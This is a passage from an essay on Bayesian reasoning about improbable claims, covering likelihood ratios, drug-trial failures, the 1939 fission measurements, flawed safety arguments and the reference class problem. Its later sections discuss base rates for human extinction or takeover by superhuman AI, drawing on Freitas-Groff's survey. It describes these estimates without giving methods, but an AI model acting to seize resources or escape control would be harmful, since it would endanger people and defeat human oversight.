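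Now suppose that the cards come out in perfect order, with the clubs from 2 to ace, then the diamonds from 2 to ace, and so on. This order had exactly the same prior as the other one, and we can trust our eyes just as much, so we should still believe that the cards lie in this order. What we should doubt is that anyone shuffled them. MacAskill puts the comparison like this, where ≫ means "is much greater than":

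P(not shuffled) × P(perfect order | not shuffled) ≫ P(shuffled) × P(perfect order | shuffled)

Suppose there was only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the dealer didn't shuffle, and that an unshuffled pack is in perfect order half the time. The left side is then 1 in 2,000 and the right side about 1 in 10^68, so the odds are more than 10^64 to 1 that the dealer didn't shuffle. Even if the prior probability of no shuffle were one in a trillion, the odds would be more than 10^55 to 1. There is no such rival explanation for the jumbled order, because an unshuffled pack would hardly ever look like that.

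MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" if it is improbable and a rival explanation, not itself wildly improbable, would make the same evidence fairly likely. He argues that the claim that we live at the most influential time in history is fishy, with poor reasoning as the rival explanation. He credits the idea to the philosopher Paul Horwich, who used it to explain what makes an event surprising.

In *Probability and Evidence* (1982), Horwich notes that an event can surprise us even if we never expected the opposite. Hardly anyone has an opinion about whether the moon will explode, but we would all be taken aback if it did. Low probability can't be the whole explanation either, since 100 tosses of a fair coin are as likely to give 100 tails as any particular jumble of heads and tails. Ballivian (2014), in *Probability and Surprising Events*, sets out Horwich's two further conditions in symbols.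 If E is the event and C is what we assumed about the circumstances, E is surprising when

P(E | C) ≈ 0 and P(C | E) ≪ P(C)

The event must be very improbable on our assumptions and also make them much less credible. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that the coin has tails on both sides. After 100 tails in a row, the odds are about 10^24 to 1 that it does. A single head would have ruled out a two-tailed coin, and we would still believe the coin was ordinary.

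Philosophers disagree about whether Horwich's definition captures surprise. *A Surprise for Horwich* (2012) accepts that improbability isn't enough but argues that the definition misses important features of surprises. *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising* agrees with Guildenstern, who says in Tom Stoppard's play that 92 heads in a row should surprise nobody because each toss was as likely to be heads as tails. That is true of a coin we know to be fair. But someone who isn't sure the coin is fair should doubt it much more after 92 heads, whether or not the run counts as surprising.

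Price recognized much of this in 1767. He wrote that if friends bet on a lottery number and someone who knows about the bet tells them it has won, they won't easily believe him, even if he has no money on it. They would believe a stranger who had never heard of the bet. The number's prior probability is the same in both cases, but the first man might have chosen that number as a joke.

The same thing can happen with names. A commenter on Xu's post said he would be suspicious if Xu had introduced himself as Lee Kuan Yew, the name of Singapore's first prime minister. Suppose that 1 in a million strangers is named Mark Xu, that Lee Kuan Yew is equally rare, and that 1 in 1,000 strangers gives a false name. If 1 in a million of these liars would pick "Mark Xu", the odds that someone who gives that name is telling the truth are about 1,000 to 1. The odds fall to about 1 to 10 for "Lee Kuan Yew"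 if 1 in 100 liars would pick it because it is famous.

### A friend who says he has won

A low prior alone, then, doesn't make a claim hard to establish. The difficulty depends on how easily error, bias or deceit could have produced the same evidence. *ECREA and lotteries* (2010) quotes a case from James Anderson that tests this rule. A friend phones to say that he has won the lottery with the first ticket he ever bought. You doubt it, so he invites you over and shows you the ticket and a newspaper with the winning numbers. Anderson thinks you should now believe him, and that you have hardly seen any extraordinary evidence.

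Suppose the friend's chance of winning was 1 in 10 million, the same as the prior for the number in the newspaper. Suppose also that a winner would make this call half the time, and that someone who hadn't won would make it once in 100,000 draws, as a joke or because he had misread his ticket. The call then has a likelihood ratio of 50,000, which raises the probability that he won to only about 0.5%. The newspaper's report raised the probability of its number to 99% because a misprint could have produced any of ten million numbers and was unlikely to produce that one, whereas a friend who is joking about winning the lottery will always name himself as the winner.

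The visit raises the odds to 50 to 1 if every real winner could show you a matching ticket and newspaper and only 1 in 10,000 false callers could. Together the call, the ticket and the newspaper have a likelihood ratio of 500 million. The objects are ordinary, as Anderson says, but he is wrong if he means that the evidence is weak.

If the friend is a keen practical joker who owns a good printer, the ticket and the newspaper will look the same. But if 1 in 10 jokers like him who falsely claim to have won would forge a match, the visit multiplies the odds by only 10, and the probability that he has won is about 5%. It would be better to wait and see whether the lottery company pays him.

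## How far can an argument about mechanism shift the odds?

A lottery company can confirm whether the friend has won, but for an event that has never happened there is often nothing to check yet. The main evidence is then an argument about how the event would come about, which critics have examined and failed to refute.

### The false-positive ceiling

Let E be the fact that someone has described a plausible mechanism for a claim H and that the description has survived criticism. As with Bem's experiments, the denominator of the likelihood ratio sets an upper limit:

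**likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / P(E | not H)**

The denominator of the likelihood ratio is the argument's false-positive rate, which is how often a false claim of the same kind would have an equally good argument behind it. A ratio of 100 requires that at most 1 in 100 comparable false claims be as well argued. If 1 in 5 are, the ratio is at most 5, and the argument can raise a prior of 1 in 10,000 only to about 1 in 2,000, however convincing it sounds. Raising that prior to 10% takes a ratio of about 1,100, so at most about 1 in 1,100 comparable false claims could be as well argued.

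The ratio reaches this ceiling only if all true claims have such an argument, and many don't. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. If half of all true claims have such an argument, the ratio is half the ceiling.

The false-positive rate also depends on how many people are looking for arguments. Suppose a flawed argument for a false claim has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the critics. If one person makes one attempt, an argument that gets past them can multiply the odds by at most 1,000. If a thousand people each make a separate attempt, the chance that at least one flawed argument gets through is about 63%, so learning that somebody has found a good argument can multiply the odds by at most 1.6. As with the pack of cards that came out in perfect order, a rival explanation needn't be very likely to be more probable than a claim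 with a tiny prior.

The most that an argument can shift the odds can differ from person to person. For someone who knows only that experts haven't refuted the argument, the limit depends on how often experts fail to refute false claims. An expert who checks every step herself has better evidence, and her limit depends on how often she would miss the flaw in a bad argument. She may rarely miss one, but few people have measured how often they do.

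### Drugs that should have worked

In medicine, researchers can check arguments about mechanism against results, because clinical trials eventually test many of them. The best-known failure concerns drugs for irregular heartbeats. After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These patients were more likely to die suddenly, and doctors knew that the extra beats could turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which chaotic electrical activity stops the heart from pumping. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, so they should have saved lives. Doctors prescribed drugs of this class without evidence that they reduced sudden deaths, according to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*.

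The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, randomly assigned patients to the drugs or a placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to the final figures in NEJM Journal Watch (1991).

Most of the argument was right. The extra beats were associated with sudden death, and the drugs suppressed them. But the case for the drugs depended on suppression preventing deaths, and nobody had tested whether it did.

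The argument may also not have survived much criticism. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, relies on an account by the philosopher Bennett Holman, which he assumes is correct. Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the theory, had warned that only a minority of patients needed their extra beats suppressed. At a conference on what evidence the regulator should require, the chairman had support from drug companies and cut off critical discussion several times. The regulator then accepted suppression of the extra beats as sufficient proof that a drug worked. If this account is right, the apparent agreement among experts was weak evidence, because a false theory would have been accepted at such a conference about as easily as a true one.

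The philosopher Jeremy Howick concludes that doctors should trust statistics from trials over arguments about mechanism. But a trial covers only certain patients, and applying its result to others also requires an argument about mechanism. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's result from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions.

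Drug industry records are a better guide than a single failure to how often arguments from mechanism fail. Companies normally have a mechanism in mind before they test a drug on people, along with encouraging results in cells and animals. Even so, *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) puts the share of new drugs in early trials that eventually win approval at only 10%, "despite strong vetting for disease activity". *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) collected failure rates from 25 publications covering 1963 to 2017. The average failure rate for each decade was between about 80% and 91%, and it was no lower in the 2010s than in the 1960s. pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling* reports a more recent approval rate of 6.7%.

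Some of these drugs failed for reasons unrelated to the mechanism. Filipova and colleagues attribute about 77% of failures to biological causes, which include side effects as well as lack of benefit, and the rest to commercial, strategic or undisclosed reasons. Several of these researchers work for organisations that campaign against animal experiments or develop alternatives, and they blame poor animal models for much of the failure. Groenen, a critic, has offered other explanations, including decisions made during clinical development, and they answer him in *Six decades of evidence*. The dispute is about why drugs fail, but sources with no stake in animal testing also put the failure rate at around 90%.

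The 90% figure is the share of well-argued drugs that fail, which is different from the argument's false-positive rate, the share of useless drugs that someone can argue for well. Hingorani, Kuan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics*, show how far apart the two can be. They assume that about 100 of the 20,000 human protein-coding genes help cause a typical common disease, so a protein picked at random has a 1 in 200 chance of being a useful target. If laboratory experiments detect 80% of the real targets and give false alarms for 5% of the others, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16. It raises the probability that the target is real from 0.5% to only 7.4%, so 92.6% of positive results are false.

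A failure rate above 90% is compatible with fairly strong evidence if the prior was low enough. A false-alarm rate of 5% limits the likelihood ratio to 20, so with the same prior, positive results would be right only 9% of the time even if the experiments never missed a real target. Cutting false alarms to 0.5%, while still missing a fifth of the real targets, would raise the ratio to 160 and make positive results right about 45% of the time.

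Hingorani and colleagues get these results by assuming that researchers pick pairs of proteins and diseases at random and that drugs fail only because the protein plays no part in the disease. Researchers surely choose better, and drugs fail for other reasons too. If 1,000 genes mattered in each disease, the prior would be 5% and positive results from the same experiments would be right about 46% of the time.

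A good mechanism can still make later evidence much more convincing. On Science-Based Medicine, the eye surgeon David Weinberg considers a clinical trial with the same error rates, and so the same likelihood ratio of 16. He thinks 50% is a reasonable prior for a drug with sound laboratory work and promising early trials, and a positive result raises it to 94%. For homeopathy, which could work only if much of physics and chemistry were wrong, he generously allows a prior of 5%, and the same result raises it to 46%. A prior of 1% would rise to 14%.

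Drug trials also show which part of the argument tends to fail. Phase 1 trials mostly test whether a drug is safe and how the body handles it, and phase 2 trials test whether it helps patients. Between 2006 and 2015 only 30.7% of drugs passed phase 2, the lowest rate of any stage, according to *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes an analysis of some sixty drugs that companies discovered with AI. About 80 to 90% passed phase 1, well above the usual rate, but only about 40% passed phase 2, not far above the usual rate. The sample is small, but it suggests the companies had become better at designing molecules without becoming much better at knowing which mechanisms matter in patients.

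### What genetic evidence adds

Arguments from genetics are stronger. Some people carry gene variants that change how a protein works. If they get a disease unusually often or rarely, the protein is probably involved, and a drug that acts on it might help.

In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) checked 29,476 pairs of drug targets and diseases against published genetic findings and found support for 7.3% of the pairs. Drug programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to the market as those without it.

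That figure is a ratio of two success rates, so it must be converted to a likelihood ratio. If 10% of all programmes succeed, a ratio of 2.6 implies that about 23% of those with genetic support succeed and about 9% of those without. Learning that a programme has genetic support raises its odds of success from 1 to 9 to about 3 to 10, which is a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. On Jeffreys's scale, this is barely worth mentioning. But all these programmes had already passed some vetting, so 2.7 measures only what genetics adds to the other evidence. Even this increase in the odds is worth a great deal of money to a company that pays for a dozen failures for every successful drug.

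Minikel and colleagues counted most associations from large genetic surveys only if the p-value was below 5 in 100 million, a threshold that a variant with no real link to the disease would pass about once in 20 million tests. Passing it can therefore multiply the odds that the variant is linked to the disease by at most about 20 million. For a drug to work, researchers must also have identified the right gene, and the drug must act on it in the right direction and be safe at a useful dose. The p-value covers none of these steps, so their error rates limit how far the whole argument can shift the odds. Success was 3.7 times as likely when the support came from inherited diseases caused by a single gene, probably in part because there is less doubt about which gene is responsible.

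The 2.6 is also uncertain. Researchers found most of the genetic support after the drug programmes had begun, so the figure doesn't directly show what happens when a company picks its targets by genetics. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* makes this criticism of earlier estimates. King and colleagues, however, found that support from single-gene diseases predicted later successes. According to *ct-validation*, a paper that presents open software for such comparisons, the 2.6 is also hard to reproduce because it relies on a commercial database and custom processing.

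### Nuclear fission in 1939

A mechanism is sometimes close to decisive, but a correct argument about mechanism can also barely shift the odds. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that if some element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, it could sustain a chain reaction and give off enormous amounts of energy. Nobody had produced such a reaction, and Szilard spent years looking for a suitable element without finding one. His reasoning was correct, but he could have reasoned the same way if no such element existed, so the argument had a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence that one did.

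In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nuclei had split. Szilard now had a candidate for a chain reaction, but whether uranium could sustain one depended first of all on how many neutrons each split nucleus released. Szilard later recalled that Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when asked what he meant, said ten per cent.

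Within a few months, a Paris group had measured about 3.5 neutrons per fission and groups in New York about 2. The modern value is about 2.4, and all the early results were well above 1. Suppose a laboratory had a 1 in 50 chance of reporting such a surplus by mistake, for example by miscounting the neutrons from its own source. Starting from Fermi's 10%, one such result would raise the probability that fission releases enough neutrons to about 85%. A second from a laboratory that used different methods, and so made independent errors, would raise it to 99.6%.

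The number mattered so much because the rest was arithmetic. If each fission sets off two more, then after 80 rounds there are more than 10^24 fissions, about as many as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The long record of elements that couldn't sustain a chain reaction was no longer much evidence about uranium, because physicists had measured the property that made uranium different. Researchers had no such measurement for the heart drugs. They had measured the effect on extra beats many times, but not the effect on deaths.

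Even so, the neutron counts didn't prove that a reactor or a bomb would work. Most natural uranium is an isotope that absorbs many neutrons without splitting, and it was unclear whether enough neutrons would be left to sustain a chain reaction. Fermi's team settled that question in Chicago in December 1942 with the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

### When the argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the opposite situation, in which scientists calculate that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. They point out that such a calculation only gives the probability of the catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

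**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

The second part covers the possibility that the argument is mistaken. P(X | not A) is the probability that someone would give to the catastrophe without the argument.

In their main example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

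The formula also works for arguments that a catastrophe is likely. Suppose an argument gives a probability of 90%, there is a 20% chance that the argument is sound, and the fallback is 0.4%. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.004 × 0.8, or about 18%. The table shows how much the fallback matters in each case.

| Argument's estimate | Chance that it is sound | Fallback | Overall probability |
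|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 0.1% | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 1% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.4% | about 18% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% | about 21% |

When the argument gives a tiny probability, the overall probability depends almost entirely on the fallback and the chance of error. The fallback hardly matters when the argument gives a high probability, because the result then depends on how likely the argument is to be sound. If that chance were 5% instead of 20%, the overall probability would drop from 18% to about 5%.

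Even careful arguments can be wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that the top ones get, and many flawed papers never need retracting. They also distinguish three ways an argument can fail. The background theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The model can leave something out, as in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, where a neglected reaction helped produce an explosion of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The calculation can also be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

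Their real-world test case is the fear that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth. One influential paper used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk from "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves, at less than 2 in a billion per year for an American accelerator. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, over a million times the reported risk. The accelerator's safety case did contain a mistake. It relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, even though nobody would be around to observe a planet that hadn't survived. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed and corrected this after the accelerator had been running for five years, and the corrected risk was even lower.

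*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 in a talk about the Large Hadron Collider. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small. Even if the argument had only a one in a trillion chance of being wrong, the figure would be of very little use in estimating the actual risk.

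The fallback is hard to choose. Ord and colleagues think it would be too bold to set it below 0.15% for the collider without a substantive argument. That seems too high, because a flaw in the proof of safety isn't evidence of danger, and a black hole would still have to form, fail to evaporate and grow quickly to destroy the Earth. They accept similar reasoning about dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't end the world, but with no plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to. The collider is a harder case because physicists had at least described possible mechanisms, but describing a mechanism should raise the fallback only as much as its likelihood ratio justifies.

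They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% chance that it is right raises the estimate to about one in 10 million.

### A limit on the premises

The formula can make an alarming estimate look more modest than it is. In the example above, a 20% chance of being sound sounds sceptical, since it means that the argument is probably wrong. But suppose the person who gives that 20% also started with a prior of 0.4% for the catastrophe. Here A means that the argument's premises are true, and if they are, the catastrophe is 90% likely. The premises and the catastrophe can't be true together more often than the catastrophe is true, so

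P(A) × P(X | A) ≤ P(X)

P(A) ≤ 0.4% / 90% = 0.44%

Before seeing any evidence for the premises, this person can't consistently give them more than a 1 in 225 chance (about 0.44%) of being true. Even that is possible only if the catastrophe couldn't happen any other way. If half of the 0.4% comes from other causes, the limit falls to about 0.22%.

Calling the premises 20% likely is therefore already a large departure from the prior. Raising them from 0.44% to 20% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 56. By the false-positive ceiling, at most 1 in 56 comparable sets of false premises could look as good as these. The formula combines the probabilities correctly, but it can't supply that evidence. (Strictly, the fallback should also be lower than 0.4%, because the prior already included the chance that the premises were true. This makes almost no difference to the 18%.)

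People can easily miss the departure because they usually judge premises one at a time. If each of an argument's four premises looks about 67% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true is about 20%. Each judgement sounds moderate, but together they multiply the prior probability that all four are true by at least 45. Joe Carlsmith's argument about the risk from AI likewise multiplies the probabilities of six premises.

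The limit shows that the numbers conflict, but not which one is wrong. A sceptic can keep the prior of 0.4% and conclude that the premises are much less likely than they look, or that they don't make the catastrophe 90% likely. A defender of the argument can reply that the 0.4% came from counting past cases without considering these premises, and that there is direct evidence for them. Anyone in 1938 who thought a chain reaction in uranium very unlikely had to think it unlikely that fission would both release enough neutrons and lead those neutrons to split more nuclei. After physicists had measured the neutrons, it would have been absurd to reject their count because the prior for a chain reaction was low.

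The defender's reply is much weaker if "20%" only means that nobody can rule the premises out. When people know little about a subject, they usually can't refute a premise even if it is false, so their failure to refute it has a likelihood ratio close to 1. To justify the 20%, the defender has to point to something that would probably have looked different if the premises were false.

### Arguments with shared premises

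One argument with a ratio of 20 can't do much for a claim with a very low prior, so defenders of such claims often offer several. If each had a ratio of 20, two would seem to give 400, and ten would give about 10 trillion. But, as with repeated medical tests, the ratios multiply only if the errors are independent. The general rule for two arguments is

P(E1 and E2 | not H) = P(E1 | not H) × P(E2 | E1, not H)

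The last term is the chance that the second argument looks good if the claim is false and the first argument looks good. If both arguments depend on the same mistaken premise, this chance can be close to 1.

Suppose several arguments for a claim share a premise. If the claim is false, there is a 4% chance that the premise is also false but everyone accepts it, which makes every argument look convincing. Otherwise, each argument has an independent 1% chance of looking convincing because of its own mistake. Each argument then has a false-positive rate of about 5%, so its likelihood ratio is at most about 20. But two arguments both look convincing just over 4% of the time when the claim is false, so their combined ratio is at most about 25, not 400. With ten arguments, the limit is still about 25. A claim with a prior of 1 in 10,000 could therefore rise to about 0.25%, whereas multiplying the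 ratios for just two arguments would suggest almost 4%.

The studies of heart drugs had this weakness. Each new study that showed a drug suppressing extra beats was evidence for that effect. But any conclusion about deaths depended on the same premise in every study, that suppression would save lives. According to Leefmann, companies also published the same study several times in different journals, which made the body of evidence look larger without adding to it.

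Several arguments for the same conclusion give stronger support if they would fail for different reasons. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano's 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for using more than one argument. Giddings and Mangano first argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and destroyed it long ago. If they could lose their charge as well, any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

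These arguments aren't completely independent, since they all use some of the same physics, so multiplying their separate chances of error would understate the risk that they all fail.

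## What if the base rate comes from the wrong reference class?

The calculations so far have mostly started from a given prior, such as 1 in 10,000. For an unprecedented event, that number usually comes from choosing a reference class and counting cases. Two people who choose different classes for the same event can end up with priors that differ by a factor of a thousand. They will then disagree by about the same factor over how strong the evidence has to be, even if they agree about everything else.

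### The reference class problem

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the best-known rule for choosing a reference class, which is to take the narrowest one with adequate statistics. *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 2013) illustrates the rule with a baseball game. The New York Mets are about to play at home, with Dwight Gooden pitching and Keith Hernandez batting. A forecaster has the Mets' winning rates for all home games and for home games when Gooden pitches, but no figures for games with Hernandez. Under Reichenbach's rule, the probability of a win is the Mets' winning rate in home games when Gooden pitches.

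Narrowing the reference class makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer of them. The narrowest class contains only the Mets' next game, and nobody knows the winning rate in that class until the game is over. Suppose the Mets have won 48 of 80 home games (60%), including 12 of the 16 that Gooden pitched (75%). Chance alone could easily move the 60% by 5 points and the 75% by 11. Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class with adequate statistics, but it doesn't settle whether 16 games are adequate.

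Another philosopher, Henry Kyburg, dealt with this by giving each class a range instead of a single rate. As Loui explains, Kyburg normally preferred the narrower class, but not if its range was so wide that it contained the broader one's. If the narrow class gives 0 to 100% and the broad one 30 to 50%, the broad one is more useful. If the narrow class gives 10 to 60% and the broad one 40 to 80%, they conflict, and Kyburg preferred the narrow class. Sometimes two classes conflict and neither class lies inside the other, as with home games at 40 to 80% and Hernandez's games at 30 to 70%. Kyburg's rules then allow neither, so one has to look for another class, ideally home games in which Hernandez bats.

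People who argue about unprecedented events are usually in this last position. An AI system more capable than any human would be a new technology, a new kind of intelligent agent, and another thing that people have said might kill everyone. These classes overlap, but none contains the others, and their rates of disaster differ enormously. The right class to use would be the intersection of all three, which has no past cases.

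The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that the reference class problem affects accounts that define probability as a frequency and also versions of most others, including those that treat it as a degree of belief. He thinks that part of the problem disappears once we accept that every probability is relative to a description. A flight has one probability of crashing given the airline and another given the make of aircraft, and both can be correct. But a passenger still has to decide which probability to use, and Hájek concedes that this part remains.

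### Narrowing a class is the same as updating

Narrowing the reference class from the Mets' home games to Gooden's home games has the same effect as starting with the Mets' home games and updating on the fact that Gooden will pitch. A hypothetical example shows that the two methods give the same number. Suppose people have feared 1,000 inventions, and 10 of these caused a disaster. A hundred of the inventions had some feature M, such as the ability to spread without human help, and 8 of those hundred caused a disaster.

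| | Disaster | No disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With M | 8 | 92 | 100 |
| Without M | 2 | 898 | 900 |
| All feared inventions | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Suppose somebody invents another thing with feature M. One person narrows the class to inventions with M and reads 8% off the top row. Another keeps the broad class, starts from odds of 10 to 990, and treats M as evidence. M was present in 80% of the disasters and 9.3% of the harmless cases (92 of 990), so its likelihood ratio is about 8.6. Multiplying the odds by 8.6 gives 8 to 92, which is also a probability of 8%.

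Two people can appear to disagree about the base rate when one has used a piece of information to choose the reference class and the other has treated it as evidence. The danger is counting it twice, as when someone starts from 8% because the invention has M, then multiplies the odds by 8.6 for the same reason and gets 43%.

This mistake is easy to make in a verbal argument. A person might compare AI to the arrival of humans among other animals because AI could be more intelligent than we are, and then raise the estimate for the same reason. Sceptics can make it too. If they take their prior from the record of failed predictions of doom, that record already includes how often people predict doom when none is coming, so they can't use the same failures again to show that the latest prediction is weak evidence.

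The same record that gives the 1% base rate shows that inventions with M are eight times as dangerous as the average, so it would also be a mistake to stay at 1%.

Real records are rarely this good. The top row may contain only two or three cases, or none. People may also have picked M after seeing which inventions caused disasters, and with only ten disasters to explain, anyone who searches long enough will find some feature that most of them happen to share. Without a trustworthy count, the likelihood ratio has to come from an argument about why M matters, and that argument's false-positive rate limits how high the ratio can be. Uranium in 1939 was an unusually good case because physicists knew which feature mattered and could measure it.

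### Five classes for extinction from AI

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects reference classes for human extinction caused by superhuman AGI by 2070. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The priors ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how Freitas-Groff interpreted and combined the classes, and the averages fell between about 0.03% and 4%. He calls the exercise rough and non-academic, and offers the figures as a starting point that people should adjust.

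The table gives his fifty-year figures. The last column shows the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude and so gives very small rates more influence.

| Reference class | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species affected by the arrival of a more capable one | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Known threats of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
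| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| AI systems so far | 0 to 0.10% | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Defects in consumer products | almost 0 to 59% | 2.3% | 0.065% |

(No mean can be higher than the maximum, so the row for AI systems must contain a slip. The survey seems to repeat the ten-year maximum there, and fifty times its highest annual figure would be about 0.5%.)

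Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the reference class of a more capable species arriving. People already use this analogy when they compare our future to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends on humans. He also pointed out that most arguments about AI risk are about intelligence in general. If intelligent agents tend to seize resources, intelligent animals should have done so too, and we can check whether they did.

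About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) and 67% of the genera died out after humans arrived. But humans are only one of eight species of great ape, and as far as he knows the other seven have caused no extinctions. Dividing the 50% by eight gives 6%. If all 450 or so primate species count as intelligent, the figure falls to 0.1%. He also includes mammal predators introduced to islands, each of which raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points.

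Even people who agree that the arrival of an intelligent species is the right class can therefore get 50% or 0.1%, depending on which species they call intelligent. The lowest figure is hard to defend, because it treats a lemur as being as good a model for superhuman AI as a human. Dividing by eight is easier to defend. Carlsmith has observed that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice, so greater intelligence doesn't always bring that sort of power.

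The rate among megafauna also depends on how humans arrived. Humans seem to have wiped out 62 to 80% of these animals in the Americas and Australia, where they appeared suddenly, but only 11 to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Suddenness works like feature M. Someone who expects AI to overtake us within months could use the higher range, and someone who expects it to take decades could use the lower one.

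One objection to the whole reference class is that humans killed animals by hunting them and spreading disease, which may have little to do with how an AI would kill people. Freitas-Groff answers that both are ways of expanding into an ecosystem without regard for the others living there, and that an AI might do the same by different means. That is a fair reply about motive, but it doesn't show that the rates would be similar.

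His class of known threats includes asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war, climate change and biological attacks. The class seems reasonable because people argue that AI, too, could kill everyone, and extinction is hard to bring about by any route because nearly every human has to die. But an asteroid has no goals, and he expects an agent that pursues goals to be more dangerous than an accident. Natural threats may also look rarer than they are, because humans could only exist to count them on a planet where they had so far survived. The class could also make the base rate for AI too high, because he included only threats with an empirical estimate, and a less well-established threat like AI might deserve a lower number.

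The rates for these threats also combine how often an event happens with how likely it is to kill everyone if it does. The risk from asteroids is low mainly because large ones hardly ever hit the Earth, which has no bearing on AI. The second quantity is more relevant. For the few threats where he could estimate it, the average was 0.12%, more than twenty times the fifty-year figure in the table.

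Superhuman AI would be an invention, so its most obvious reference class is past inventions. One problem with this class is that someone has to judge which past inventions would have looked threatening at the time. Another is that none of them has caused human extinction.

He found the record of existing AI systems uninformative about extinction. A public database contained at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems had killed people, and he had to extrapolate from these to one that kills eight billion. A normal distribution gave an annual probability of zero, while a Pareto distribution, which allows for rare and enormous events, gave one as high as 1 in 10,000. None of the distributions passed a test of fit to the data.

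Data on product defects are plentiful, but it is unclear what kind of defect would correspond to a catastrophe. If any recall counts, 58.5% of car models have had one within fifty years. If only a customer's death from recalled meat counts, the figure is about 2 in 10 billion. Both figures come from the same reference class, but they differ by a factor of nearly three billion.

A reader suggested a class that might fit better than any of these, the other human species that lived alongside *Homo sapiens*. They competed with us for resources more directly than mammoths did. He had looked into it and thought that our ancestors might have driven one of about 18 species to extinction, or roughly 6%. But researchers disagree about what killed the others, and some partly interbred with us, so he left the class out. It was narrower, but it lacked the adequate statistics that Reichenbach's rule requires.

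He also estimated the share of humanity's resources that AI might come to control, and got much higher figures, between 5% and 60% with averages of 16 to 26%. For this estimate he could add governments and corporations to the reference class, since they are in some sense more intelligent than any individual and control a large share of the world's wealth, though how far an organisation's wealth is separate from its members' is debatable. He expects the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent loss of control as well as extinction, to lie between his two sets of figures. The prior therefore depends on the exact claim as well as on the reference class.

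### Estimating a rate when nothing has happened

No invention has ever killed everyone, but that observed rate of zero doesn't justify a prior of zero, just as ten safe flights don't show that a type of aircraft can't crash. With a prior of zero, no evidence could make extinction more probable, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero.

The usual solution is to begin with a probability distribution over the unknown rate and update it on the harmless cases. The beta distribution makes this easy. It has two parameters, a and b, and an average of a/(a + b). After n cases without an event, the average becomes

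**estimated rate = a / (a + b + n)**

The values a and b can be read as the numbers of disasters and non-disasters in a set of imaginary earlier cases. Freitas-Groff set both to 0.5, known as the Jeffreys prior, which gives 0.5/(n + 1). Laplace's rule sets both to 1, which gives 1/(n + 2). Someone who considers disasters rare from the outset might choose a = 1 and b = 99, which gives 1/(n + 100).

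| Harmless cases so far | Jeffreys prior | Laplace's rule | Prior with an average of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.09% |

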